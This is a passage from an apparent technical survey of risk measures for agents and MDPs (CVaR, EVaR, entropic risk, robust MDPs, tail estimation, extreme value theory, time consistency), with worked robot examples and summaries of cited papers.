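A model beyond the limit incurs a charge, and a small theta makes the charge prohibitive, so minimizing over theta enforces the limit. Every model in the CVaR set also lies in the EVaR set, because its log(Q/P) never exceeds log(1/alpha) and neither does the average of that quantity. EVaR is therefore at least as large as CVaR at the same alpha. For policy B the difference is considerable:

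| Measure | Models allowed | Disaster probability in the worst model | Risk of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | only P | 0.01 | 5 |
| Entropic, theta = 0.01 | all reweightings of P, with a penalty | 0.60 | 300 − 209 = 91 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.05 | no probability raised more than 20-fold | 0.20 | 100 |
| EVaR, alpha = 0.05 | relative entropy at most log 20 | 0.77 | 384 |
| Worst case | all reweightings of P | 1 | 500 |

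### Kusuoka's theorem

Law invariance restricts the set of models behind a coherent measure. Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that every law-invariant coherent measure is built from CVaRs. In the version Ziegel (2013) gives in *Coherence and elicitability*, the measure amounts to the largest weighted average of CVaRs over a given set of weightings. Each weighting covers CVaR levels from 0 (the worst case) to 1 (the mean).

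The reason is easiest to see with n equally likely outcomes. Under law invariance, swapping the costs of two outcomes leaves the risk unchanged, so the opponent may rearrange the probabilities of any permitted model. The most harmful arrangement orders the probabilities by cost, with the highest probability on the highest-cost outcome. The resulting distribution is a weighted average of uniform distributions over the k worst outcomes, for k from 1 to n. The mean cost under each uniform distribution is the CVaR at level k/n.

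A list with only one set of weights gives a coherent distortion measure, the class that Majumdar and Pavone recommend for robots. For example, a weight of 0.9 on the mean and 0.1 on CVaR at alpha = 0.05 gives policy B a risk of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5. EVaR requires more than one set of weights. In either case, a designer who accepts coherence and law invariance only has to decide how much weight each part of the tail should get.

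### From risk-averse to robust MDPs

Engineers who distrust their models can account for that directly with a robust MDP, which replaces the single table of transition probabilities with a set of tables. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest mean cost under the worst table in the set. In the standard "rectangular" version, the next-state probabilities for each state and action vary independently of the others, so the agent can plan one state at a time.

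Optimizing a nested coherent risk measure is the same problem as solving a rectangular robust MDP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that applying CVaR at every step is equivalent to letting the opponent raise each next-state probability by a factor of up to 1/alpha. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) traces such results back to a 2012 paper by Takayuki Osogami on exponential utility. In *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, Zhang, Hu and Li (2023) replace the fixed set of models with a penalty on the opponent's choices and prove an exact equivalence for convex measures, in which the two problems give every stationary policy the same value. Their risk measure covers only the randomness of the next state. Earlier formulations also covered the agent's random choice of action, which made the set of models depend on the policy, unlike in a standard robust MDP.

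This equivalence is useful to an agent that trains in a simulator. If the agent minimizes nested CVaR at alpha = 0.05, the risk it computes is an upper bound on its mean cost in the real world, provided that no real transition probability is more than 20 times the simulated one. For example, if a wheel slips with probability 0.01 in the simulator, the real wheel could slip with probability up to 0.2 and the bound would still hold.

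But the guarantee covers only the mean cost. If policy B actually loses the robot with probability 0.20, the computed CVaR of 100 equals its true mean cost, while its true CVaR is 500. The same margin can protect against either bad luck or an inaccurate model, so an agent that needs protection from both needs a larger margin.

A static measure gives the opponent one allowance for the whole episode. For static CVaR, the opponent can make any path through the states at most 1/alpha times as likely as it is under the agent's probabilities. For static EVaR, the expected relative entropies of the steps may sum to at most log(1/alpha). An opponent who uses the allowance early has less left later, so the choices in different states are linked and the problem is no longer rectangular. Hau and colleagues warn against concluding from the representation theorem that any risk-averse MDP reduces easily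 to a robust one.

The two kinds of allowance can give very different estimates of risk. Suppose that a loss of 500 occurs only if three safeguards fail at three successive steps, each with probability 0.05, so that the probability of the loss is 0.000125. At alpha = 0.05, the opponent of a static CVaR can multiply this probability by 20, to 0.0025, which gives a risk of 1.25. The opponent of a nested CVaR can apply a factor of 20 at every step, which makes each failure certain and gives a risk of 500. This higher figure is reasonable if a common flaw could disable all three safeguards, but it is far too high if engineers have good evidence that they fail independently.

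### Events with probability zero

CVaR lets the opponent multiply a probability by up to 1/alpha, but an event with probability zero stays at zero. Relative entropy is infinite for any model that gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under P. None of these measures therefore protects an agent against an event to which it has assigned zero probability, for example because its samples contained no disaster.

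This follows from law invariance, so switching to another law-invariant measure will not help. Changing the loss from an outcome with probability zero does not change the distribution of Z, so every such measure gives the same number whether the loss from the excluded disaster is 500 or five million.

In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) give a five-state example of an agent near a cliff. The agent's model gives the catastrophic state a probability of zero and predicts a mean cost of −57.5, a gain. They compare how much an opponent can raise this cost by changing the model by up to 0.25 under different distances. Under relative entropy, the worst mean cost is 3.4, and the catastrophe still has probability zero. Under the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves between states, the opponent shifts 0.40 of the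 probability onto the catastrophe and raises the mean cost to 345.

A limit of 0.25 does not mean the same thing for both distances, so the gap between 3.4 and 345 is not very informative. On relative entropy, that limit corresponds to EVaR at alpha = 0.78, which is hardly cautious. The zero is more informative, because no finite limit on relative entropy would change it. Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the largest mean cost over a Wasserstein set is still a coherent risk measure. It is not law invariant, because it depends on the distances between states.

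A simpler remedy is to never estimate a probability as exactly zero. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary safe crossing to the record, so fifty safe crossings give an estimated disaster probability of 1/52. Policy B then has a CVaR of about 192 at alpha = 0.05, and the agent takes the detour. Both remedies require the designer to have thought of the disaster, listed it as an outcome, and given it a cost.

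### A formula in place of evidence

Suppose a delivery robot has recorded 100 battery failures in 10,000 trips, and one child running into its path in 100 trips. It estimates both probabilities at 0.01. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends to about 0.012 for the battery and 0.054 for the child. CVaR at alpha = 0.05 allows each probability to be as high as 0.20. As an allowance for model error, that limit is far too pessimistic about batteries, and using it for both ignores how much less data the robot has about children.

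The two reasons for caution also call for different responses to data. An agent that distrusts its model should become less cautious as evidence accumulates, so a fixed alpha is wrong for it. A fixed alpha does suit an agent that dislikes gambling with a life, because that agent should be as cautious after a million trips as after ten.

Ganguly and Křetínský make the set shrink as the agent learns. Their agent holds a belief about which of several types of environment it is in, and the size of its Wasserstein set is proportional to the entropy of that belief, which measures the agent's uncertainty. In their example, the agent can crawl across a bridge, which is slower but always safe, or sprint, which ends in a fall if conditions are hostile. It crawls until it is about 98.3 percent sure that conditions are benign, and then sprints.

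An agent that minimized the mean cost under the same belief would switch at exactly the same point. Near the switch, the set adds the same amount to the cost of both actions, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Ganguly and Křetínský note that the threshold does not depend on their risk setting, and attribute this to the symmetry of the example. The amount added to crawling is also hard to justify. At even odds, crawling gets a worst-case cost of 682, although the agent knows that it is safe in both types of environment. The size of the set reflects how much the agent doesn't know, but not which actions that ignorance affects.

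### Separating model error from chance

Soft-robust methods give the agent a probability distribution over models, usually from Bayesian statistics, and apply a risk measure to that distribution. Most of them average over the randomness within each model, so they account for the risk of model error but not the risk of bad outcomes from that randomness. RASR, short for "risk-averse soft-robust", applies the entropic measure or EVaR to both kinds of risk at once.

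Hau and colleagues tested RASR on three small benchmark problems and scored each policy by its EVaR at alpha = 0.01. In one problem, a swimmer in a river, the model uncertainty is small but matters a lot. RASR's policy had a risk of −50, compared with −7 for a risk-neutral method, where negative values are gains. In another problem, controlling a population, the uncertainty is large but has little effect. RASR had a risk of 7,020 and the risk-neutral method 7,259, while four methods that were cautious only about the model had risks between 8,628 and 8,874. RASR minimizes EVaR, so its good EVaR scores are expected, but Hau and colleagues report that it also did better when they measured risk by VaR or CVaR.

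RASR depends on the assumption that a new model is drawn independently at every step. Hau and colleagues prove that the agent can then replace the distribution over models with its average. An agent that thinks a part's failure rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.02 per step will act exactly like one that is certain the rate is 0.01. In practice, the unknown rate usually stays the same throughout. Over 100 steps, the probability of four or more failures is about 2 percent if the rate is redrawn at each step and 7 percent if it is fixed. The assumption therefore leaves out the long runs of bad outcomes that a wrong model produces.

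Fixed but unknown models are harder to plan for because the agent's history contains information about the model that its current state does not. For example, a robot that has survived forty crossings is probably on firm ground, but its position on the grid does not record this. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) apply the risk measure to model uncertainty alone and identify which monotone, law-invariant measures still let an agent plan state by state. Only the worst case and the best case do when the model is fixed, though the mean also does if the model is redrawn at every step. CVaR and the entropic measure fail in both settings.

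*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2025) gives the designer two separate settings, a distortion measure that expresses the dislike of chance and a Wasserstein distance epsilon. At every step, the agent takes the measure's largest value over all cost distributions within epsilon of the estimated one. The distance limit alone would not change how policies rank, because under the version of the distance used in the paper, the worst case raises the CVaR of any cost by exactly epsilon/√alpha. Coache and Jaimungal therefore also require the alternative distributions to have the same mean and variance as the estimated one. Policy A, whose cost is certain, then keeps its score of 10, while the score of policy B rises.

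## Tail sensitivity: how much a rare catastrophe counts

The tail sensitivity of a risk measure is how much its value changes when a rare outcome becomes worse or more likely. The axioms hardly restrict it. The mean and the worst case satisfy them all, but a one-in-a-million disaster barely changes the mean, while it determines the worst case.

### A one-in-a-million catastrophe

Suppose a policy has a one-in-a-million chance per episode of a catastrophe that costs 1,000,000, and otherwise costs nothing. The table gives the policy's risk under seven measures, and its risk if the catastrophe were twice as costly or twice as likely.

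| Measure | Risk | Twice as costly | Twice as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, alpha = 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| CVaR, alpha = 0.05 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Spectral, g(u) = √u | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,414 |
| EVaR, alpha = 0.05 | about 258,000 | about 516,000 | about 273,000 |
| Entropic, theta = 0.001 | about 986,000 | about 1,986,000 | about 987,000 |
| Worst case | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

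CVaR at alpha = 0.05 multiplies the probability by 20, so the risk is 20 times the mean. The entropic measure weights the catastrophe by exp(1,000), a number so large that its rarity hardly matters. For a catastrophe of cost L and probability p, the entropic risk is then very nearly

L − log(1/p)/theta,

which here is 1,000,000 − 13,816. Making the catastrophe ten times rarer would lower the risk by only about 2,300.

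The coherent distortion measures that Majumdar and Pavone recommend are also called spectral measures. Under such a measure, the risk of a single catastrophe is g(p) × L, where g is the distortion function, so the designer can choose how strongly the agent reacts to small probabilities. For example, the square root in the table turns one in a million into one in a thousand. The risk is always proportional to L, because spectral measures are positively homogeneous.

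The measures differ this much only for rare, large losses. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2017) compares three of them for a normally distributed cost. At alpha = 0.05, VaR, CVaR and EVaR are about 1.64, 2.06 and 2.45 standard deviations above the mean, and choosing among them makes little difference.

### What VaR leaves out

The full figures for Majumdar and Pavone's two nearly identical costs show how much can lie beyond VaR's level. The three outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2:

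| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | VaR, alpha = 0.3 | CVaR, alpha = 0.3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 1.8 |
| Controller 2 | 1 | 1.99 | 10 billion | 1.99 | about 6.7 billion | about 2 billion |

VaR ranks controller 2 first, although one in five of its runs ends in ruin and even the mean ranks it lower. At any alpha below 0.2, VaR would rank the controllers correctly. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) therefore suggests calculating VaR at several levels.

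They also describe a common financial strategy with the same weakness. A trader sells options that pay out only after an extreme market move. The trader nearly always keeps the fee but very rarely takes an enormous loss, which VaR misses. They remark that a trader may even prefer VaR for this reason, since the trader does not personally bear the losses.

### When a probability of failure is enough

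A chance constraint, which limits the probability that the cost exceeds some threshold r, amounts to a limit on VaR:

P(Z > r) ≤ alpha exactly when VaR ≤ r.

Chance constraints therefore ignore severity, as VaR does, but this does no harm if all failures are equally severe. When the only possible loss is a fixed L, limiting CVaR to r (with r below L) is equivalent to requiring that the failure probability p satisfy p ≤ alpha × r/L. The designer might as well limit the probability directly, which avoids having to assign a value to L.

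Severity matters when some failures do more harm than others. If a safety constraint treats every collision with a pedestrian the same, it gives a car that can no longer avoid a collision no reason to brake, even though braking could save the pedestrian's life.

Designers also have to decide whether to limit several failures separately or jointly. Sarykalin and colleagues note that there is little guidance on this choice or on the right level for a limit. A robot that keeps each of twenty hazards at a 1 percent probability has an 18 percent chance of at least one failure if the hazards are independent, and up to 20 percent if they are not.

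Small chances add up, so an owner who will tolerate a 1 percent chance of catastrophe over 10,000 trips can allow only about a one-in-a-million chance on each trip.

### The ceiling on CVaR

If costs are never negative, CVaR cannot exceed the mean divided by alpha. The worst fraction alpha of outcomes contributes alpha × CVaR to the mean. The remaining outcomes contribute zero or more, so

alpha × CVaR ≤ E[Z], and therefore CVaR ≤ E[Z]/alpha.

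The two sides are equal when all the cost falls within the worst fraction alpha of outcomes, as it does for the one-in-a-million catastrophe. At alpha = 0.05, no catastrophe can count for more than 20 times its expected cost.

If two policies each have a probability below alpha of incurring any cost, CVaR ranks them in the same order as the mean, because it multiplies both means by the same factor. Suppose the alternative to the one-in-a-million catastrophe is a 1 percent chance of a repair costing 101. The means are 1 and 1.01 and the CVaRs are 20 and 20.2, so an agent that minimizes CVaR accepts the risk of catastrophe. The entropic measure at theta = 0.001 gives about 986,000 and 1.06, so an agent that minimizes it accepts the risk of the repair instead.

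### Which response is right

An agent with that entropic measure would also accept a certain loss of 980,000 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000, terms nobody would accept for fire insurance. CVaR's proportional response is much easier to defend, unless large losses are disproportionately bad in a way the cost function does not reflect.

*Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (Herdegen, Khan and Munari, 2024) turns this idea into a formal test. A measure is sensitive to large losses if every policy that might have a positive cost becomes unacceptable, with a risk above zero, once all its costs and savings are multiplied by a large enough factor. VaR and CVaR both fail this test. For example, the earlier policy that injures a bystander with probability 0.01, at a cost of 100, and otherwise saves 50 has a CVaR of −20, which stays negative however much the cost and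 saving are scaled up. The entropic measure at theta = 0.01 also accepts the original policy, with a risk of about −47, but rejects it once both amounts are multiplied by more than about 4.5.

Herdegen and colleagues prove that a translation-invariant measure whose risk grows at least in proportion to scale passes the test only if its value per unit of scale approaches the worst case as the loss is scaled up. A designer who wants every sufficiently large gamble to be unacceptable must therefore accept near-worst-case caution about large catastrophes, as the table shows for the entropic measure.

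The conflict disappears for policies that can cause harm but never produce savings. CVaR then passes the test, because any chance of harm makes it positive, while VaR still fails. This strengthens the case for recording harm separately from savings.

### Choosing alpha and theta

In CVaR, alpha determines how much it is worth spending to remove a rare catastrophe. Suppose an owner would spend up to 100 per episode to remove a one-in-a-million catastrophe whose expected cost is 1. CVaR multiplies that expected cost by 1/alpha, so alpha should be 0.01. If CVaR is instead constrained to stay below a limit r, and p is the highest tolerable probability of a catastrophe costing L, then alpha should be pL/r. With pL = 1, as in the first example, and a limit of 50, alpha is 0.02.

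A designer could also set r to the largest tolerable cost and alpha to the tolerable probability of exceeding it. Since CVaR is never below VaR, keeping CVaR under r then guarantees that the cost exceeds r with probability at most alpha. But with alpha at one in a million, the agent has to learn from only one episode in a million.

Theta is harder to set. The entropic risk of the catastrophe is about 1.7 at theta = 0.000001, about 2,200 at 0.00001 and about 862,000 at 0.0001. The catastrophe starts to dominate when theta × L exceeds log(1/p), which is about 13.8 here. A designer who misjudges the largest loss by a factor of ten can set theta on the wrong side of that threshold.

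The Chernoff inequality, which also underlies EVaR, connects theta to a tolerable probability. Costs of z or more have a probability of at most p if

entropic risk ≤ z − log(1/p)/theta.

For z = 1,000,000 and p = one in a million, theta = 0.001 gives a limit of about 986,000. This limit is useless for controlling ordinary costs because it would allow a guaranteed cost of 900,000. Lowering theta to 0.000014 gives a more sensible limit of about 13,200, but a policy then passes only if the probability of catastrophe is below about 0.17 in a million, a sixth of what the designer intended to allow.

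*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes a way to avoid guessing the risk parameter theta. The designer sets only the tolerable probability alpha, and the algorithm searches over policies and theta together for the lowest entropic value at risk (EVaR).

### Costs with no ceiling and harm that cannot be undone

Some costs, such as legal liability or damage from a spreading fire, have no natural upper bound. Suppose a cost exceeds z with probability 1/z² for every z above 1. Its mean is 2 and its CVaR at alpha = 0.05 is about 8.9, but its entropic risk is infinite for every theta, because exp(theta z) grows faster than 1/z² shrinks. Entropic risk is also infinite for any other heavy-tailed cost, meaning one whose large values become rare more slowly than exponentially. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) therefore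 restricts its method to costs whose exponential has a finite mean, and *Optimal Portfolio Problem Using Entropic Value at Risk* (2014) makes a similar assumption for EVaR.

Entropic risk is infinite both for a policy that risks this cost in half of all episodes and for one that risks it once in a million, so the agent cannot tell which is safer. Optimizing the worst case has the same problem. If staying switched off is the only option with a bounded cost, the agent will stay off, and if every option's cost is unbounded, all options tie.

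Capping the cost makes the entropic risk finite, but the cap then determines its value. At theta = 0.001, a cap of 100,000 gives a risk of about 77,000, and a cap of 1,000,000 gives about 972,000. CVaR stays at about 8.9 under both caps. However, CVaR is also infinite whenever the mean cost is infinite. For example, if the cost exceeded z with probability 1/z, only VaR would be finite, at 20.

The total loss from an irreversible harm depends on how heavily the agent's designer discounts the future. A permanent loss of 1 per step adds up to 100 if each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, and to 1,000 if the factor is 0.999. Most designers choose this factor for computational convenience, yet here it changes the weight of the harm tenfold. Designers can avoid this by limiting the probability of the harm over the agent's whole lifetime, which also suits a loss that no later gain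 can repair. They can still apply a separate risk measure to recoverable losses.

### How many samples a tail estimate needs

The usual estimate of CVaR averages the worst fraction alpha of the observed costs, so a smaller alpha leaves fewer observations to average. With n episodes, its standard error is roughly

√(Var[max(Z − VaR, 0)]/n)/alpha.

For an exponentially distributed cost with mean 1, the variance in this formula is 2 alpha − alpha², so a standard error of 0.1 requires about 3,900 episodes at alpha = 0.05, 200,000 at alpha = 0.001 and 200 million at alpha = 0.000001.

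An all-or-nothing catastrophe is worse, because it is hard to measure at any alpha. Estimating its probability p to within 10 percent takes about 100/p episodes. If p is one in a million, that is 100 million episodes, including about 100 catastrophes. Even showing with 95 percent confidence that p is no higher than one in a million takes about 3 million episodes without a catastrophe.

With only 10,000 episodes, the samples will almost certainly contain no catastrophe, and the estimated entropic risk will then be 0, when the true value is about 986,000. Taking the logarithm of a sample average also biases the estimate downwards. If the cost is heavy-tailed, the true entropic risk is infinite, but the estimate from any sample is finite.

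An agent acting over many steps needs even more data. For nested CVaR, Mortensen and Talebi prove that the number of samples needed for high accuracy in the hardest problems grows as 1/alpha², so lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.001 would multiply it by 2,500. For the entropic measure, the number of samples they prove sufficient for learning grows exponentially with theta times the effective length of the episode.

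No finite number of samples is enough to learn the worst case. The proof considers an action that either always leads to a permanently good state or has a small chance of leading to a permanently bad one. If that chance is one in a million, 100,000 trials will all end well with probability 0.90, and the agent will then have no evidence to distinguish the action from a perfectly safe one, even though their worst cases are completely different. However many trials the agent runs, the bad state can be rare enough that the agent will probably never see it.

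VaR is easier to estimate than CVaR. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives error bounds for VaR that hold however heavy the tail is, but its bounds for CVaR require a tail that is not heavy. Sarykalin and colleagues count ease of estimation as an argument for VaR when there is no good model of the tail. They also warn that comparing the two at the same alpha is unfair, because CVaR depends on outcomes further into the tail. In one of their credit examples, CVaR at alpha = 0.05 equals VaR at alpha = 0.01. VaR is stable partly because it leaves out the outcomes that are hardest to estimate, which may be the ones the designer cares about.

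### Extrapolating from large costs to extreme ones

Extreme value theory estimates the far tail from costs that are large but not extreme. Its central theorem states that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which costs exceed a high threshold u follow approximately one family, the generalized Pareto distribution. This family has a scale sigma and a shape xi, with a larger xi meaning a heavier tail. In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) use it to train agents. Their algorithm picks a threshold, fits sigma and xi to the excesses, and estimates

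CVaR ≈ u + (sigma/(1 − xi)) × (1 + (s^xi − 1)/xi), where s = P(Z > u)/alpha.

Suppose an agent has run 10,000 episodes and needs to estimate CVaR at alpha = 0.001. Only ten episodes lie in that tail, but 500 episodes, or 5 percent, exceed a lower threshold u. With u = 100, sigma = 10 and xi = 0.4, the formula gives a CVaR of about 274.

The method replaces missing data with an assumption about the tail's shape, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. Raising xi from 0.2 to 0.6, with the other numbers unchanged, raises the result from 187 to 519. If the threshold is too low, the excesses may not follow the assumed family, and if it is too high, too few remain to fit. Davar and colleagues choose the threshold with automatic goodness-of-fit tests and use the ordinary average if none passes. They also keep the estimated xi away from 1, where CVaR becomes infinite. This stabilizes training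 but excludes the heaviest, most dangerous tails by assumption.

The original algorithm recalculates the risk once for every policy parameter, which is too slow for neural networks. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) calculate all the adjustments together instead. They trained networks to offset losses on an option by trading a stock, minimizing CVaR at alpha = 0.001 in a simulated market with rare jumps. On 100,000 ordinary test paths, the networks trained with and without extreme value theory had the same mean error, −1.31 (a gain). On 3,000 paths from the 0.1 percent of cases with the highest option payouts, training with extreme value theory reduced the mean error from 17.49 to 10.03 and the largest error from 114.27 to 84.36.

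The improvement on these paths is substantial, but Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that overall risk does not necessarily fall by as much. In their separate comparison of training runs, both methods ended with similar CVaRs on validation data, and extreme value theory mainly made early training faster and steadier.

Extrapolation also requires the catastrophe to be a more extreme version of something the agent has already seen. Ten thousand records of fuel costs contain no information about the chance of falling into a crevasse. A designer with a simulator can make rare events happen more often and then correct for their true frequency, a technique called importance sampling. Davar and colleagues point out that this requires knowing which conditions to make more common.

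To extrapolate to a yes-or-no failure that has not yet happened, a designer needs to find a graded quantity behind it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. For each test query, they measure the probability of a harmful answer, even if the model usually refuses. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a transformed scale, and extend it to predict the highest probability among many more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and because it fits only ten values, its forecasts depend a good deal on which queries the test included. For a robot, the graded quantity could be its smallest distance from an obstacle on each trip.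 This would help to predict collisions that follow a pattern of near misses, but not a collision caused by a sudden brake failure.

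## Time consistency: whether today's judgment of risk agrees with tomorrow's

An agent can assess the risk of the same plan several times during an episode, each time with more information. Time consistency requires that if one plan is no riskier than another in every situation that could arise tomorrow, and the two incur the same losses until then, it is also no riskier today. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera, 2016) traces research on the idea to a 1960 paper by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. It also connects the idea with Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule behind dynamic programming, which states that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal at any later point.

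Let rho_t(Z_t, ..., Z_N) be the risk that the agent assigns at step t to the costs from step t to the end. It is one number for each situation the agent could be in at that step. In Majumdar and Pavone's definition, the measures rho_0, rho_1 and so on are time consistent if, for all steps s < t and all cost streams Z and Z′, the two conditions

Z_i = Z′_i for i = s, ..., t − 1

rho_t(Z_t, ..., Z_N) ≤ rho_t(Z′_t, ..., Z′_N) in every situation

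imply that rho_s(Z_s, ..., Z_N) ≤ rho_s(Z′_s, ..., Z′_N).

A time-consistent agent can still change its mind. It may prefer the detour today, learn tomorrow that the rubble is stable, and then prefer to cross. The definition excludes only a change of mind that would happen no matter what the agent learned.

### Six equally likely costs

Static CVaR violates the definition. Suppose a plan has six equally likely costs, and tomorrow the agent will learn which of two branches it is in. One branch has costs of 20, −20 and −20, and the other has three costs of 0. Let alpha be 2/3.

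In the first branch, the worst two thirds of outcomes are 20 and −20, which average 0, so the CVaR is 0. The CVaR of the second branch is also 0. Today, the worst two thirds of outcomes across both branches are the four costs 20, 0, 0 and 0, which average 5. An agent with a CVaR limit of 0 therefore rejects a plan today that it is certain to accept tomorrow. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate the problem with a decision tree of this kind.

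The two judgments differ because a saving of 20 counts towards tomorrow's CVaR in the first branch, where no worse outcome is left to fill the worst two thirds. In today's CVaR, zeros from the other branch take its place. With alpha = 2/3, the imaginary opponent who distorts the agent's probabilities can multiply each by up to 1.5. Tomorrow, the opponent can therefore raise the probability of the cost of 20 from 1/3 to 1/2. Today, the opponent can also make the first branch less likely, which allows it to make 20 the only possible cost within that branch.

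*Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) gives a condition, stability by pasting, that excludes such mismatches. If one permitted probability model is used up to some step, and any other permitted model is used from there in each situation, the combined model must also be permitted. For coherent measures, this condition is equivalent to time consistency. CVaR fails it. With four equally likely outcomes and alpha = 3/4, no permitted model can give an outcome a probability above 1/3, yet pasting permitted models together can give two outcomes a probability of 1/2 each.

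CVaR can only err in the direction shown in the six-cost example. An opponent can distort the probabilities within each branch without changing the probabilities of the branches themselves, so today's CVaR is never below the average of tomorrow's CVaRs. An agent with a CVaR limit may therefore reject something today that it is certain to accept tomorrow, but it will never accept something that it is certain to reject tomorrow. Acciaio and Penner (2009), in *Dynamic risk measures*, treat avoiding each of these errors as a separate requirement, weaker than full time consistency, and call the two requirements weak acceptance consistency and weak rejection consistency.

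VaR meets both of the weaker requirements. If the probability of exceeding a limit is at most alpha in every branch, it is at most alpha overall, and if it is above alpha in every branch, it is above alpha overall. But VaR violates the full definition. Suppose two branches are equally likely. Plan X has a 4 percent chance of losing 500 in the first branch and a 6 percent chance in the second, while plan Y has a 4 percent chance in the first and a 20 percent chance in the second. At alpha = 0.05, both plans have a VaR tomorrow of 0 in the first branch and 500 in the second. Today, X has a VaR of 0 because its overall chance of loss is 5 percent, while Y has a VaR of 500 because its overall chance is 12 percent.

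### Branches that can no longer occur

Majumdar and Pavone distinguish time consistency from what they call the local property, under which the robot's best decision in every state should not depend on scenarios already known to be impossible.

Suppose the rescue robot has a 5 percent chance of a call-out today and otherwise stays in its shed at no cost. On a call-out it can take the detour, at a certain cost of 10, or cross the rubble, with a 1 percent chance of losing 500. At alpha = 0.05 the CVaRs are:

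| | Detour | Crossing | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the morning | 10 | 5 | Crossing |
| After a call-out | 10 | 100 | Detour |

In the morning, the agent plans to cross. If a call-out comes and it recalculates the CVaR, it takes the detour. The morning plan depends on what happens in the shed, although the robot will be out of the shed when it carries out the plan. If a day in the shed carried a loss of 1,000, both plans would have a morning CVaR of 1,000, so the agent could follow either.

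The risk score after the call-out does not have this defect. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that monotonicity and translation invariance are enough to prevent it, provided that translation invariance holds for every amount the agent knows when it calculates the risk. Suppose two plans have the same costs in branch B and different costs elsewhere. Lowering the first plan's costs outside B far enough makes them no higher than the second plan's everywhere, and raising them far enough makes them no lower. An agent that knows it is in B knows that this adjustment is zero there, so its risk does not change. By monotonicity, the two plans must therefore have the same risk in B. The shed affects the robot's decision only if the robot keeps to a plan it chose before it knew about the call-out.

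### Nested measures and Ruszczyński's theorem

A nested measure, which reapplies a one-step measure at every step, is time consistent because later costs affect its value today only through tomorrow's risk. If tomorrow's risk is no higher in any situation, monotonicity ensures that today's risk is no higher either.

In 2010, Andrzej Ruszczyński proved the converse, that every time-consistent measure has this form. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, list the conditions, which are monotonicity, translation invariance and a risk of zero for a stream of zero costs. The result is

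rho_t(Z_t, ..., Z_N) = Z_t + r_t(Z_{t+1} + r_{t+1}(Z_{t+2} + ... + r_{N−1}(Z_N))),

where each r is a one-step measure, possibly a different one at each step.

For a single cost Z at the end, the proof takes a few lines. Let Y be tomorrow's risk of Z. Tomorrow Y will be a known number, so its own risk will be Y. Z and Y therefore have equal risk in every situation tomorrow, and by time consistency they have equal risk today:

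rho_t(Z) = rho_t(rho_{t+1}(Z)).

Repeating the step up to the end of the episode gives the nested form.

An agent with a nested measure can plan as an agent that minimizes the mean does. If V_t(x) is the lowest achievable risk from state x at step t, then

V_t(x) = the smallest value, over all actions, of the step's cost + r_t(V_{t+1}(next state)).

At every state, the agent picks the action with the lowest risk from there on, so its decisions also have the local property. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this construction for robots, with a coherent distortion measure at each step. In the six-cost example, nested CVaR is 0 today because it is 0 in both branches tomorrow. In the call-out example, nested CVaR is 10 for the detour and 100 for the crossing, both in the morning and after a call-out.

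### What nesting does to small probabilities

The earlier example of three safeguards showed that nested CVaR can be as high for a very unlikely loss as for a certain one. The same happens at alpha = 0.1 if a loss of 500 requires three successive failures, each with probability 0.1. The probability of the loss is one in a thousand. Static CVaR is 5, but nested CVaR is 500.

A milder alpha at each step can't solve this in general. At alpha = 0.464, the three steps together multiply the probability by ten, and nested CVaR falls to 5. But if the same one-in-a-thousand loss can happen in a single step, nested CVaR multiplies its probability by only 2.15 and gives about 1.1. The right alpha depends on how many steps lead to each disaster, and one agent may face disasters of both kinds. It also depends on how finely the designer divides time, which is usually decided by engineering convenience.

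*Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, Gupta and Shao, 2024) reports that earlier work has shown nested measures can be too conservative. They can also be less cautious than static ones. Suppose each of 100 steps has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the episode with a loss of 500. The total probability of the loss is 0.095, so static CVaR at alpha = 0.1 is about 476. Nested CVaR at the same alpha raises the chance at each step to one in a hundred, which gives a total probability of 0.63 and a risk of about 317. Nesting exaggerates the risk of disasters that require a chain of unlikely events, but not of those that a single event can cause at any step.

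### Why entropic risk is time consistent

For the entropic measure, the static and nested values are equal. Write E_t for the mean given what the agent knows at step t, so that

rho_t(Z) = (1/theta) log E_t[exp(theta Z)].

Multiplying tomorrow's risk by theta and taking the exponential undoes the logarithm:

exp(theta rho_{t+1}(Z)) = E_{t+1}[exp(theta Z)].

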